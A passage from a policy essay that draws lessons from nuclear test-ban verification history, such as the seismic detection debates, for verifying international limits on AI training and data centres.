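Early expert estimates of what monitors can do may be badly wrong. Romney overstated the number of suspicious Soviet and Chinese earthquakes roughly elevenfold, and the Geneva experts relied on an identification method that failed. Both made their estimates before anyone had much data, as people assessing AI verification must now. The claim that nobody can find a data centre below 10 megawatts could therefore be far too pessimistic, and the claim that five years of work would make rules on data centres verifiable could be as premature as the Berkner panel's hopes for a grid of unmanned stations, which nobody built.

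The record also supports funding research before deciding that a problem can't be solved. Comparing surface waves with P-waves was only a promising idea until seismologists had data from many explosions. Designs for AI verification also need to be tested, including by skilled teams that try to defeat them.

The seismologists' success does not mean that AI verification will succeed. They succeeded because explosions and earthquakes differ physically in a way a tester cannot easily disguise. Permitted and forbidden training runs may look much more alike, since both use the same chips for similar calculations. Today's doubts about AI verification could prove wrong, as Romney's did, or right, as Robinson's did about zero yield.

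No one can yet say whether doubts about AI verification have been self-fulfilling by the three tests used for the test ban. Harack and colleagues give reasons to think the doubt about data centres is avoidable, and delay could make verification harder as the number of untracked chips grows. But there is little evidence that the doubt itself has changed what governments do. Baker, Kulp and colleagues report that American and Chinese officials backed away from stricter rules because they feared falling behind each other. Better verification might reduce that fear, but some governments would rather lead in AI than agree to a limit.

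As in the test-ban disputes, how doubters respond to missing data says more about their motives than how strongly they doubt. A government that distrusts AI verification could test monitoring devices in its own data centres and start a register of new chips without a treaty or foreign inspectors. Refusing to do so would be hard to explain as caution about cheating, though it would not prove bad faith, since trials cost money and could expose company secrets.

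Better monitoring alone would not produce an AI agreement, just as it did not end underground testing in the late 1960s. Governments also sign treaties without monitoring. AMC Insights (2026) reports that nearly 40 per cent of arms-control agreements have no oversight, and calls this a political choice. It describes such agreements as fragile, but the 1963 test ban had no verification system of its own and is still in force.
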